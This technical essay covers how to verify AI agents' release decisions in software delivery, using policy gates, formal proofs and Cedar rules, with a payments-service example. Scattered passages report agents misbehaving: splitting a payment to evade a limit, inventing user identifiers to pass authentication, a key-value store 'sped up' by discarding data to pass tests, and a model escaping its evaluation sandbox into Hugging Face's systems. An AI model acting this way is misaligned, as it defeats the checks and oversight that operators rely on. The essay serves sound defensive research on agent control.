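# Verifying the decisions of AI agents in software delivery

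## Software delivery, and the decisions agents now make in it

Software delivery is the process that takes a change in a program's source code to the people who use the program. For most online services, a pipeline automates most of this process through a series of steps that build the change, test it and install it in production, the machines that serve users. People have usually made the difficult decisions, such as whether a failed test matters or whether a trial release looks healthy enough to extend to everyone. AI agents have begun to make some of these decisions. An agent here is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in a loop. For example, it reads a test report, picks a next step, calls the program that performs it, and reads the result. An organisation that hands such decisions to agents will want to know that the decisions still satisfy its policies,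 which are its requirements for what may reach production and when.

Coding agents triggered more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments on the hosting platform Vercel in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier, according to a statement by Vercel's Guillermo Rauch that the software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Rollback Is the Product*. The count includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site that agents produce in large numbers, so it shows who starts changes but is weak evidence about production traffic. The same post cites telemetry from the analytics firm Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. This suggests that more changes now enter pipelines without any person having read them, though the telemetry does not connect those merges with later failures.

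### From commit to production

A change begins as a commit, a recorded edit to the source code. The engineer usually proposes it in a pull request, where colleagues read it and accept or reject it before it joins the main copy of the code. The pipeline then produces a build, the packaged form of the program that machines can run. A build digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of that package, lets every later step confirm that it is handling the same build.

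Unit tests then exercise small pieces of code on their own, and integration tests exercise several pieces together. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, so a failure doesn't always mean there is a bug. Engineers rerun these tests or quarantine them so that their results no longer block the release. A security scan checks the libraries in the build against public catalogues of known vulnerabilities, which give each vulnerability a CVE number and a severity rating, the highest being "critical".

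Continuous delivery aims at confidence that the code is "always production ready" (Morris, 2026), but a person still decides when to release it. In continuous deployment, the pipeline releases a passing build without waiting for a person to decide. The pipeline diagrams in *The Self-Healing Canary* (Dubois, 2026), a talk on using agents in releases, show the same stages for both practices, from build and test to staging and production, but the continuous delivery version includes a manual step.

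Careful teams rarely give a new version to all users at once. They first run it as a canary, which receives a small share of real traffic while the old version serves the rest, and compare the two on measures such as the error rate. They then either promote the new version, extending it to everyone, or roll back to the old one. A feature flag, which is a switch inside the running program, gives finer control. Teams can deploy new code turned off, and operators can then turn it on for a tenth of users, or off again, without installing anything.

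Infrastructure as code extends version control to the machines software runs on. Text files describe which servers, networks and permissions should exist, and a tool creates or alters the real ones to match. This makes changes easy to review and repeat, but a one-line edit can also expose a database.

Policy as code treats the organisation's requirements in the same way. A requirement such as "never deploy a build with critical vulnerabilities" becomes a rule in a policy language such as Rego, used by the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, or Cedar, from Amazon Web Services. The pipeline sends the policy engine a structured description of a proposed action, and the engine evaluates the rules and returns a verdict. The check is a gate if its verdict allows, refuses or escalates the action before it takes effect. Such gates run at considerable scale without any language model. *From Release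 Days to Continuous Promotion* (Maldonado and Denev, 2026) describes the release platform at ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco. The platform handles more than 9,000 promotions a month and more than 137,000 gate evaluations every 30 days, or about fifteen per promotion. A central service keeps the release calendars, approvals, exceptions and audit records. The paper presents this system as groundwork for promotions by agents.

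### What an agent adds

A conventional pipeline can automatically promote a canary or roll it back by comparing a metric with a preset threshold, so the same measurements always produce the same decision. Thresholds can't settle some cases, such as a log full of unfamiliar errors, or a rise in response times that might come from the canary or from an unrelated surge in traffic. An agent can read the log, look up similar failures and make a judgement. But two runs on the same evidence may end differently, and the organisation no longer has a fixed rule that it can inspect beforehand. The concept paper *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery* (2026) attributes the governance problem to this unpredictability, because existing controls are designed for predictable execution and offer no way to constrain agents that make up their plans as they go.

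A fairly complete design for such a pipeline appeared in August 2025, when Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, proposed a set of specialised agents around an otherwise ordinary delivery process. (CI/CD is the usual abbreviation for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change, together with continuous delivery or deployment.) One agent sorts test failures, one assesses vulnerabilities, one watches the canary, one adjusts feature flags and one writes up incidents afterwards. A policy engine judges their proposals, and a separate release orchestrator executes what the engine lets through. Baqar and colleagues sort the decisions into six types:

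| Decision | Inputs | Possible actions | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failures | Logs, test history, share of code the tests cover | Retry, quarantine, fail the build | Maximum retries; a budget for quarantined tests |
| Security gate | Severity of the vulnerability; whether the program can reach the vulnerable code | Block, allow, propose a fix automatically | Critical vulnerabilities always block |
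| Canary analysis | Service targets, error rate, response time of the slowest 5% of requests | Promote, pause, roll back, adjust flags | Service targets, error budgets, a cap on traffic increases |
| Deployment health | Load on processors and memory, alerts | Add capacity, roll back | No action if alerts are noisy |
| Feature flags | Business metrics, user groups, errors | Raise or lower the share of users, disable | Rate limits, a kill switch |
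| Incident response | Metrics, logs, records of individual requests | Run a prepared procedure, roll back, write a report | Human approval for destructive operations |

Some guardrails in the last column are defined more precisely than others. A machine can decide whether a scan lists a critical vulnerability, but whether alerts are "noisy" is a matter of opinion until someone defines the word. Rollback is among the actions in that row, so the guardrail as written could hold back a rollback during a flood of alerts.

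The agent sends the policy engine a record containing a proposed action, a confidence score, its evidence and a rationale. In the paper's example, the action is a rollback, the confidence is 0.91, and the evidence is a breach of the response-time target and an error rate up by 3.2%. The engine allows the action if it is a rollback, the confidence exceeds 0.8 and the environment is a canary. Otherwise, it requires approval or denies the action. A log stores the proposal, the verdict, the final action and the versions of the model and the policy.

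Two details of the published code matter for verifying such decisions. In the sample pipeline configuration, the policy engine reads the decision file that the agent's own step has just written, so a rule about error rates would depend on whatever figures that file contains. The pseudo-code for canaries checks the model's confidence before the hard constraints. When confidence is low, the function requests human approval and never reaches the line that would roll back a canary for violating those constraints. A plainly failing canary could therefore keep serving users until somebody responds.

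Baqar and colleagues also give a scheme of trust tiers for increasing an agent's freedom in stages, and a small case study. Their stated goal, though, is "verifiable autonomy in production delivery systems", and for that they look to formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property in every case its formal description covers. They name two methods: model checking, which explores all the states a model of the system can reach, and theorem proving, which constructs a proof that a computer can check. Their example of a property worth proving is that no deployment with a critical vulnerability ever gets promoted. The paper uses neither method and lists both as open problems. Its evidence for the guardrails comes from running the pipeline.

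### Acting in a pipeline run and changing the control plane

The six decision types do not include a decision to change the guardrails, which could undo all the others. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, May 2026) builds its account of agents in delivery around that case. It distinguishes data-plane authority, which covers local interventions within one pipeline run, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from control-plane authority, which covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates. An agent that reruns a failed test affects one release, but an agent that raises the permitted error rate from 2% to 5% weakens the rule for every later release, including those that involve no agent.

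The line does not sort actions by how much harm they can do. Promoting a canary changes no policy or gate, so it falls on the data-plane side, but a bad promotion can stop a shop from taking payments within minutes. Most of the systems that Barnes and colleagues discuss only propose a patch in a pull request and leave the merge to a person. Still, the distinction captures a risk that severity ratings miss, which is that a check on an agent's actions is worth little if the agent can rewrite the check. Barnes and colleagues also worry about drift, in which an organisation lets an agent generate patches, then edit workflow files, then adjust thresholds, and finds each step reasonable at the time.

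The survey by Barnes and colleagues provides a baseline for 2026. They found no publicly documented system that let an agent change the control plane without human approval. None of the systems they reviewed formally verified the agent's behaviour; safety came from external controls such as pull-request reviews, repository permissions and policy gates. The survey drew on research prototypes and on documentation from vendors including GitHub, GitLab, AWS, Google and Datadog. Barnes and colleagues call it a synthesis of representative examples and warn that vendors' pages may be incomplete or skewed by marketing, so the findings apply only to the systems they reviewed.

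The research literature had not filled the gap by the autumn. In a mapping study with a search date of 11 October 2026, Balasubramanian (2026, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*) classified 1,794 primary studies on the reliability and scalability of cloud systems, including systems operated by agents. The study identified dependable agentic operations as one of the main gaps. The count is uncertain because a language model screened titles and abstracts using one author's criteria. The gap is consistent with what Barnes and colleagues had found in May.

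### What products allowed by late 2026

The first of their two findings now looks less secure. In June 2026, AWS (2026) added release management to its DevOps Agent as a preview. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent reviews a code change against the organisation's standards, runs its own tests and reports a recommended action, which can be BLOCK. The agent only gives advice in this preview, but in September AWS published a reference build in which the same agent goes much further.

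A team gives the agent a goal, such as raising the share of visitors who put something in their basket by 10%. The agent thinks of a change, creates a feature flag, has a coding tool write the code behind it, gets a release review, merges the code and triggers the deployment. It runs an experiment on 10% of traffic, and if the new variant wins, it sets up a staged rollout to 20%, 30% and 40% of users, after which the flag service LaunchDarkly extends the change to everyone. The agent also configures the metrics that trigger a rollback in LaunchDarkly. Under its instructions, once a person has confirmed the goal, the agent runs every step itself and stops only if a step fails or the experiment brings no clear win.

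Barnes and colleagues count rollback thresholds and deployment policies as part of the control plane. Here an agent configures the rollout stages and rollback triggers for its own releases, with no approval at that point. A person arguably approved the pattern in advance, since the written instructions prescribe exactly three stages and always require an error-rate metric, but a language model has to interpret those instructions. AWS placed other limits in the code of the server that executes the agent's requests, restricting them to one repository, one branch and one application, on the grounds that limits at that level "cannot be misinterpreted". The three stages and the compulsory review are in the written instructions, which even allow a fully unattended setup to skip the review as a declared exception.

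The build runs on a demonstration shop with synthetic traffic, so it does not show whether any company lets an agent do this to real customers, or what GitHub or GitLab now allow. But it does mean the first finding needs qualifying if it is read as a claim about everything vendors have documented.

The second finding should also be read more narrowly. On 1 December 2026, AWS opened a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to the rules that limit what an agent can do, as Wheatley reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026). Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements. Customers write rules in plain language, and Greenlight turns them into deterministic ones and looks for gaps, conflicts and combinations of access that permit something nobody intended, according to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners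 A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026). The fullest account of the proofs is *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Before the rules take effect, a solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for any path that breaks a rule. Afterwards, a gateway outside the agent enforces the rules at every call and blocks any tool that nobody has approved.

Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, describes what the proofs assume. Tools must report truthfully what they did, so the proofs do not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permission analysis covers the gateway that the customer names and does not establish that the agent cannot reach another one. The proofs concern only the rules and the gateway, so the model may still propose any action. Barnes and colleagues' statement therefore holds if "agent behaviour" means what the model decides,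 but if it means which actions get through, AWS now sells a service, in preview, that attempts the proof.

AWS also describes a mathematical check inside its DevOps Agent that determines whether an edit to infrastructure files loosens permissions beyond recommended practice. The proof is about the edit, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### A payments service with six policy clauses

A single example makes it easier to see what each kind of verification can reach. Suppose an online shop runs a payments service and lets an agent decide whether to promote its canaries. The agent can read test results, scan reports and the canary's metrics, and it has tools for promoting a build and for rolling one back. (The scenario resembles the one in *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery*, where a payment service goes out during peak traffic.) The shop's policy has six clauses:

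- **R1.** No promotion of a build with a known critical vulnerability.
- **R2.** No promotion if the canary's error rate exceeds the baseline by more than 2 percentage points.
- **R3.** A database schema change needs an engineer's approval of that same build within the previous 24 hours.
- **R4.** Rollback of a failed canary must happen within 10 minutes.
- **R5.** The agent may not change the rules, gates or monitors.
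- **R6.** "Avoid risky releases at busy times."

R1 and R2 follow guardrails that Baqar and colleagues propose, except that R2 clarifies the error-rate limit. Their guardrail blocks promotion when the error rate differs from the baseline by more than "2%", which could mean percentage points or a proportion of the baseline. R2 uses percentage points, so if the old version fails on 0.5% of requests, the canary can fail on up to 2.5%, five times as many. Under the proportional reading, the limit would be 0.51%.

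The baseline in R2 is the old version, running alongside the new one. R3 concerns the structure of the database's tables, and older code may not work with a new structure. The engineer's approval applies to only one build, so it does not cover a later build that differs by even a single line.

An agent can satisfy R1, R2 and R3 by doing nothing, but it violates R4 if 10 minutes pass after a failed canary without a rollback. A gate that only refuses actions cannot cause a rollback.

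R5 puts the control plane, as Barnes and colleagues define it, off limits to the agent. If the shop used the AWS reference build, whose agent chooses rollback metrics for each release, it would have to say whether those metrics count as monitors. R6 is in quotation marks because it is still prose. "Busy times" could become a list of blocked hours in a release calendar like the one at ThousandEyes. "Risky" has no equivalent list, so until somebody defines it, the agent or an engineer has to judge whether each release is risky.

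## What it means to verify a decision

An organisation that calls an agent's decision "verified" may be making any of three claims. The *execution claim* is that the policy permits every action that takes effect. The *proposal claim* is that the agent never requests a forbidden action. The *outcome claim* is that the result is acceptable to the people responsible for the service. Each can be true while another is false, so a method that establishes one may provide no evidence for the others.

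### Execution, proposal and outcome

The claims about actions can be written as formulas over a trace, the time-ordered record of events. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, do this for agents that test the security of websites, and their definitions carry over to software delivery with little change. Call the executed events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, and write Permitted(e, h) for the statement that the rules allow action e after history h. For a promotion at the payments service, Permitted is true if the promotion meets R1 (vulnerabilities), R2 (error rate) and R3 (approval of schema changes). The execution claim is then:

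for every k from 1 to n: Permitted(eₖ, e₁ … eₖ₋₁)

The history is part of the formula because the same promotion can be allowed at noon and forbidden at one o'clock, when the approval has lapsed. For the proposal claim, let p₁, …, pₘ be everything the agent asks to do, including requests that the gate refuses, and let hⱼ be the history at the moment of request pⱼ:

for every j from 1 to m: Permitted(pⱼ, hⱼ)

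Each formula describes a single run, but a guarantee requires the formula to hold for every run the system could produce. The outcome claim depends on what happens to customers, which the trace records only in part, so it has no such formula.

When an agent asks to promote a build with a critical vulnerability and the gate refuses, the proposal claim fails but the execution claim still holds. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the agent asks to promote the build labelled "latest", which has no critical vulnerability. Before the pipeline acts, another run moves that label to a newer build that does have one, and the pipeline installs the newer build. The execution claim then fails, even though the agent asked only for a permitted action.

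A permitted promotion can also cause an outage. Suppose a build passes R1, R2 and R3 as a canary with 5% of the traffic, so the gate allows the promotion. At full traffic, the new version opens more connections than the database accepts, and payments stop. A forbidden promotion can help customers. Suppose the live version charges some customers twice, and the build that fixes this contains a library with a critical vulnerability, in a function that the payments service never calls. If the gate enforces R1, it blocks the fix, so the execution claim holds while those customers are still charged twice. Customers would be better off if an engineer forced the release through, even though the execution claim would then fail.

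*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) accepts that a good decision sometimes breaks a rule, as when a car briefly crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. It also notes that an air traffic control system could prevent all conflicts in the air by grounding every aircraft, and it proposes adding a minimum level of traffic to the requirements to rule this out.

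Experiments with customer-service and payment agents show the same distinctions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared an environment that blocked prohibited actions with one that allowed them. In the permissive environment, agents completed a violation in 41% of scenarios. In one example, the agent tried to make a transfer above the limit, but the blocking environment stopped it, so the violation was attempted but not executed. Given the same prompt in the permissive environment, the agent made two transfers of $1,000 each, which counted as splitting a payment to get around the limit. Checking each transfer alone would probably have missed this violation.

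A gate can also enforce all its rules and still let many bad decisions through. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports no executed violations in 200 gated runs of an airline-booking agent. The same rules, applied afterward to runs without a gate, flagged 24 of 100 runs by a larger model but only 7 of 200 by a smaller one. The smaller model mostly made other mistakes within calls that the policy allowed, such as booking the wrong flight or entering the wrong passenger's data.

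*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, counts violations and completed tasks separately. Its gated airline agent committed 0.01 violations per simulated conversation, but completed the task without a violation in only 47.6% of them. Without the gate, the agent succeeded even less often. In the retail simulations, eleven gated runs completed the customer's task but broke a clause of the policy, so the outcome was good by the benchmark's measure even though the execution claim was false. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise concludes that blocking unsafe actions one by one does not ensure that the task ends safely. It describes models that, once blocked, looked for another unsafe route or invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

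### Verification, testing, approval and audit

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, informally define verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation determines whether those are the right requirements. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's questions for the two, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. At the payments service, verification establishes whether a promotion kept to the 2-point limit in R2. Validation establishes whether 2 points is a sensible limit for a service that handles money, which a proof about R2 can't show.

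Testing is one way to gather evidence for verification. It exercises the real system, but only in the cases that somebody runs. The shop could replay a thousand old releases through its gate and still miss the combination of inputs that makes the gate fail. As Fisher and colleagues explain, testing can show that some good behaviour exists but never that bad behaviour is absent. An exhaustive method such as model checking can show that absence, but usually for a simplified description of the system, so the result depends on how accurate the description is.

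Approval is a decision by someone with the authority to make it. Under R3, a gate can check that an approval exists, is recent, and covers this build, but it cannot check whether the engineer read the schema change before approving it. In certification, which is similar but more formal, an independent body determines that a system complies with regulations. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one.

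An audit happens after an action takes effect, so it can find a violation but can't prevent it. The decision log that Baqar and colleagues propose lets an auditor assess the proposal claim and the execution claim separately, but it has no field for what happened to the service afterwards.

The auditor's result can also depend on how the system writes its log. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that holds a resource and delegates work on it to a second agent, under a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. If the log records the first agent's release before the second agent starts, the run satisfies the rule. If it records the release after the second agent finishes, the same run breaks the rule. The shop has this problem with R3. If an approval lapses while a promotion is spreading across the servers, the verdict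 depends on whether "promotion" means the command or the moment the last server switches over. Neither formula has a definite truth value until someone decides which meaning applies.

### Proving what an agent will choose

Researchers who work on robots, satellites and aircraft have studied something close to the proposal claim for more than a decade. The central method comes from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They build the decision-maker as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals, and plans that each state when they apply. They then prove □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, rather than □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

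This makes the problem much smaller, because nobody has to model the physical world. The researchers work out what information could reach the agent, and a model checker then tries every combination of that information and follows every path through the program. Dennis and colleagues use a tool that runs the agent's actual code, so the result does not depend on a simplified copy of the agent.

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. This proof covers only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that its motors work and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails,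 because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. Luckcuck describes a more practical case, in which researchers encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air and verified that the agent making an aircraft's decisions always obeys them.

A similar proof for the payments service would show that the agent never asks to promote a build that it *believes* has a critical vulnerability. If the scanner misses the vulnerability, the agent promotes the build and the proof remains valid. Leahy and colleagues find it unclear how to verify that an agent's internal picture of its surroundings is correct, even for agents of this type.

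The method works only if engineers can look up the agent's beliefs and plans. In a rational agent, a belief is an entry in a data structure and a plan is a piece of program text. A language model has no such entries. It computes its choice from billions of learned numbers, and engineers cannot simply read any of them as "this build is clean". Asking the model what it believes does not solve the problem, because it means relying on the system to report its internal states honestly, as *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), a paper on machines that must act with acceptable intentions, points out. The written rationale in Baqar and colleagues' log is such a report.

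Luckcuck states that the method needs AI that people can inspect, and for opaque AI he recommends checking and enforcing requirements at runtime instead. (Researchers do prove properties of neural networks, but typically narrower ones, such as whether two images that look identical to a person get the same label.) *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) keeps the important decisions inspectable by giving them to a rational agent, and uses neural networks for narrow jobs such as recognising objects in images. Delivery agents reverse this arrangement, because the language model makes the decision and the parts that people can inspect, such as the gate and the pipeline, surround it.

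### Three gaps, and the one that a proof closes

Moving the proof from the agent to the gate makes it feasible, but what is proved about the gate must still match what the organisation wants and what happens in production. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) distinguishes three places where this match can fail. The paper is about software that agents write, but its analysis also applies to delivery decisions if the gate and the pipeline are treated as the software under test.

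The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have recorded. At the shop, R2 limits the canary's error rate, but a canary that wrongly declines one valid card in ten may return no errors, because "declined" is a normal response.

The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in verification and real conditions. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) For example, the shop might assume in its checks that a canary's traffic resembles the traffic the new version will get after promotion. If the canary runs on a quiet Tuesday morning, its results are weak evidence of how the new version will handle a Friday sale.

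The *evaluation gap* is a failure of the check itself. The check accepts something that violates the recorded requirements even though the conditions it assumes hold. For example, the shop's gate might round error rates to whole percentages before comparing them. It would round a baseline of 0.6% to 1% and a canary's 3.4% to 3%, then calculate a difference of 2 percentage points instead of 2.8. Tests that use only whole percentages would not reveal the mistake.

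A formal proof would reveal it, because a proof has to cover every pair of error rates. Krentsel and colleagues say that a sound proof closes the evaluation gap for fixed requirements and a fixed description of the environment, provided the proof checker is correct. It can't close the requirement gap, because it starts from the written requirement and nobody has a complete record of what people want. People often discover what they want only when they see a system do something they dislike. A proof also can't close the model gap, because reasoning inside a description can't reveal what the description leaves out, and a more detailed description still leaves something out.

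Krentsel and colleagues illustrate both gaps with an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value saved under a given name. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup by not storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request and passed every correctness test. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients save (a requirement gap), and real clients do not send predictable values (a model gap).

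They allow an exception for tightly bounded cases. If an 8-bit adder only has to return the correct sum modulo 256 for every pair of inputs, the requirement and the environment can both be written down completely. R1 is closer to this case than R6 is, but even R1 depends on a catalogue of vulnerabilities that changes every day.

### The argument for a check around the agent

A proof about the gate may still be worth a great deal, because it might hold for any agent. The argument that it does has six premises:

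1. The rules express what the organisation meant.
2. Every action that can affect production passes a check that the agent cannot alter.
3. The delivery process keeps its invariants, the statements that must hold in every state it can reach, under every order of events.
4. The gate can decide the rules from what has happened so far.
5. The facts that the gate uses are true.
6. A refused or failed decision leaves the system safe.

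Therefore every executed decision satisfies the policy, whatever the model proposes.

The core of this argument is a theorem by David and colleagues. If any finite list of proposals passes one at a time through a gate that allows an action exactly when it is permitted given the history so far, the resulting list of executed actions always satisfies the rules. The proof is by induction. An empty list breaks no rule. If the list is compliant so far and the gate refuses the next proposal, the list doesn't change. The gate allows the proposal only if the action is permitted at that point, so the longer list is also compliant.

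The proof does not depend on where the proposals come from, whether that is a careful model, a faulty one, or one that an attacker controls through instructions hidden in a log file. David and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of the gate. The hard part is building something that fits the definition. They say that the rules and the gate's code must be right, and that every relevant action must be intercepted before it takes effect.

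Two other papers from 2026 have the same structure. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* uses induction to prove that every state the system reaches is safe, provided no action bypasses the check.

The payments service shows why the conclusion needs all six premises. One premise concerns the meaning of the rules. R3 requires an approval of "that same build", but an engineer might code it to compare version numbers instead of build digests. Two builds can share a version number, so the gate would then accept an approval for a build that the approver never saw. A rule can also omit something that seemed too obvious to write down. Barke and Murali describe an email agent that must reply to the messages it reads. The agent obeys this rule even if it leaks a password before replying.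 *Tether* (2026) offers a partial safeguard. A language model writes a proof that a policy's rules together guarantee certain invariants over traces of any length, and Lean checks the proof, but people still have to choose the invariants.

The check protects nothing if the agent can bypass it. If the shop's agent also holds an administrator's password for the servers, it can install a build directly, without going through the gate. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity evaluation, escaped its supposedly isolated environment through an unknown flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A gate can also let actions through by design, as in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), where the gate is fail-open, meaning that the action goes ahead if the gate's own code crashes. This keeps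 a crash from blocking legitimate work, but at the payments service, any input that crashed such a gate would let a vulnerable build into production.

A gate can fail because of timing even when all its verdicts are correct. Suppose that at 14:00 the canary's error rate is 1 point above the baseline, so the gate allows a promotion that takes four minutes to reach every server. At 14:01 the canary's error rate jumps by 5 points, and an automatic process rolls the canary back. The promotion continues, and at 14:04 the failed version is serving every customer, in breach of R2. David and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because their model adds an allowed action to the history at once. In a real pipeline, other events can occur between the verdict and its effect, so the invariants have to hold for every possible order of events.

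Some rules depend on the future. The shop might define the "busy times" in R6 as the hours with more payments than that day's average. The definition is exact, but nobody knows the average until midnight, so a gate that receives a request at noon has to predict whether noon is a busy time. A wrong prediction either blocks a permitted release or lets a forbidden one through.

False facts do similar damage. If the scanner's catalogue is a week old, it may report no critical vulnerabilities in a build that has one, and the gate will correctly apply R1 to an incorrect report. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists fallible judgements of this kind as one of four features of agents that strain the classical theory of enforcement, along with irreversible effects, unlimited data in actions, and untrusted text that can steer what the agent proposes. The paper therefore uses "certified" only in a restricted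 sense. For enforcement, this means certified relative to yes-or-no judgements that the theory takes as given.

Finally, refusing an action is not always safe. Suppose a release has two steps, a schema change and then a promotion. The gate allows the schema change because an engineer has approved it. The canary then exceeds the error limit, so the gate refuses the promotion. The old version is now running on tables it can't read, so payments fail even though every executed action was permitted. Rolling back to that version would not fix the problem. The gate also can't enforce R4, so the shop needs another mechanism that starts a rollback without waiting for the agent.

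## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can check

The argument for a check around the agent assumes that the rules express what the organisation meant. R1, "No promotion of a build with a known critical vulnerability", leaves open several questions that the shop has to settle before writing it in a policy language, even though it looks like the easiest clause to get right, since a program only has to read a scan report.

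### R1 in Cedar

Cedar suits the exercise because its designers kept it simple enough for automated proofs. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language in which each rule either permits or forbids requests. A rule can name a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource (the thing acted on). It can also set conditions based on the context, a record of further facts that the calling program sends with the request. The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. If no rule applies, it refuses the request.

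Suppose the shop already has a rule that permits its agent to promote builds of the payments service. A first attempt at R1 might be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"promote",
  resource
) when {
  context.criticals > 0
};
```

A `forbid` overrides every permit, so the shop would have to write any later exception for an urgent fix into this rule rather than add another permit. The bare `principal` applies the rule to engineers as well as the agent. The `action` line covers only requests that the pipeline labels "promote", so the agent may still roll back to an older build with a critical vulnerability. The bare `resource` applies the rule to every service the shop runs. The prose of R1 is compatible with all of these choices but doesn't require them.

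The condition depends on a number called `criticals`, and somebody has to choose the scanner that supplies it. Two scanners can use different catalogues or rate the same vulnerability differently. The shop must also decide whether a vulnerability counts if it is in a function that the payments service never calls. The rule also sets no limit on the scan's age, so a clean scan from last March would satisfy it.

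Missing data causes a worse problem. If the scanner crashes and the pipeline sends no `criticals` field, the condition produces an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. According to a comment in the engine's source code, Cedar then decides as if the rule did not exist. The general permit still applies, so the agent promotes an unscanned build. The blog One Cloud Please describes the same failure in a rule meant to keep outsiders away from an administrators' endpoint. Requests from outside lack the field that the rule reads, so the rule produces an error and Cedar lets them in.

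A safer version replaces the general permit and makes a clean scan a condition of permission:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"release-agent",
  action == Action::"promote",
  resource in Service::"payments"
) when {
  context has scan &&
  context.scan.tool == "scanner-A" &&
  context.scan.digest == resource.digest &&
  context.scan.ageHours <= 24 &&
  context.scan.criticals == 0
};
```

The `has` line checks that a scan record exists before the later lines read it. Those lines require a specific scanner, tie the report to this exact build, limit its age to 24 hours and require a count of zero. If a field is missing, the rule grants no permission and the engine refuses by default. But the rule controls only its own permission. If an engineer later adds a broad permit for administrators, those administrators can promote unscanned builds, which a `forbid` rule would have prevented.

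The shop can reduce the risk of errors by writing a schema, which declares the fields a request contains and which are optional. Cedar's validator rejects a rule that reads an optional field without first checking that the field is present, so it would reject the first attempt at R1 if the schema marked `criticals` as optional. A separate tool from Cedar's developers can prove that a rule never produces an error. Both checks assume that real requests match the schema.

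Nothing in R1 supports choosing 24 hours rather than four. An engineer had to pick a number, and whoever approved the original sentence may never have seen that number.

### A clause with no obvious rule

R6, "Avoid risky releases at busy times", is far less specific. The shop could replace it with a proxy, such as a freeze on all deployments between 17:00 and 21:00. A gate can enforce this freeze exactly, but it is a different requirement from R6. It blocks a spelling correction at 18:00 and allows a large schema change at 16:55, which may still be spreading across the servers when the evening's customers arrive.

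Alternatively, an engineer could judge each release. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the program calling it would have to turn some refusals into requests for approval, then resubmit the promotion with the approval in its context. This keeps R6 closer to what people intended but requires an engineer's attention.

The shop could also have a language model label each release "high" or "low" risk. A Cedar rule could then forbid high-risk releases in the evening, and the gate would always enforce it. This enforcement adds little if the agent trying to promote the build also chooses the label. Even if a separate model chooses it, Cedar doesn't check whether the label is correct, and judging the risk is the hard part of R6.

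### What a solver can prove about a policy

Once the rules are in Cedar, a program can answer some questions about every possible request. It translates the rules into a logical formula and passes the formula to an SMT solver, which either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", the theories being those of numbers, text strings, sets and so on.)

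Suppose the shop cuts the maximum age of a scan from 24 hours to four and wants to know whether the change only tightens the policy. Write *c* for the number of critical vulnerabilities and *a* for the age of the scan in hours, and leave the other conditions unchanged. The solver looks for a request that the new rule allows and the old one refuses:

*c* = 0 and *a* ≤ 4 and not (*c* = 0 and *a* ≤ 24)

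The part in brackets is false only if *c* differs from 0 or *a* exceeds 24. The first contradicts *c* = 0 and the second contradicts *a* ≤ 4, so the new rule accepts no request that the old one rejects. When the solver searches for a request that only the old rule accepts, it finds a clean scan that is ten hours old. Two versions are equivalent if neither search finds a request.

The solver can report a difference between two rules that an engineer would consider equivalent. If *c* is the number of vulnerabilities a scanner finds and somebody rewrites *c* = 0 as *c* < 1, the solver reports a difference at *c* = −1. The count can't be negative in practice, but the schema allows −1 because it only requires an integer.

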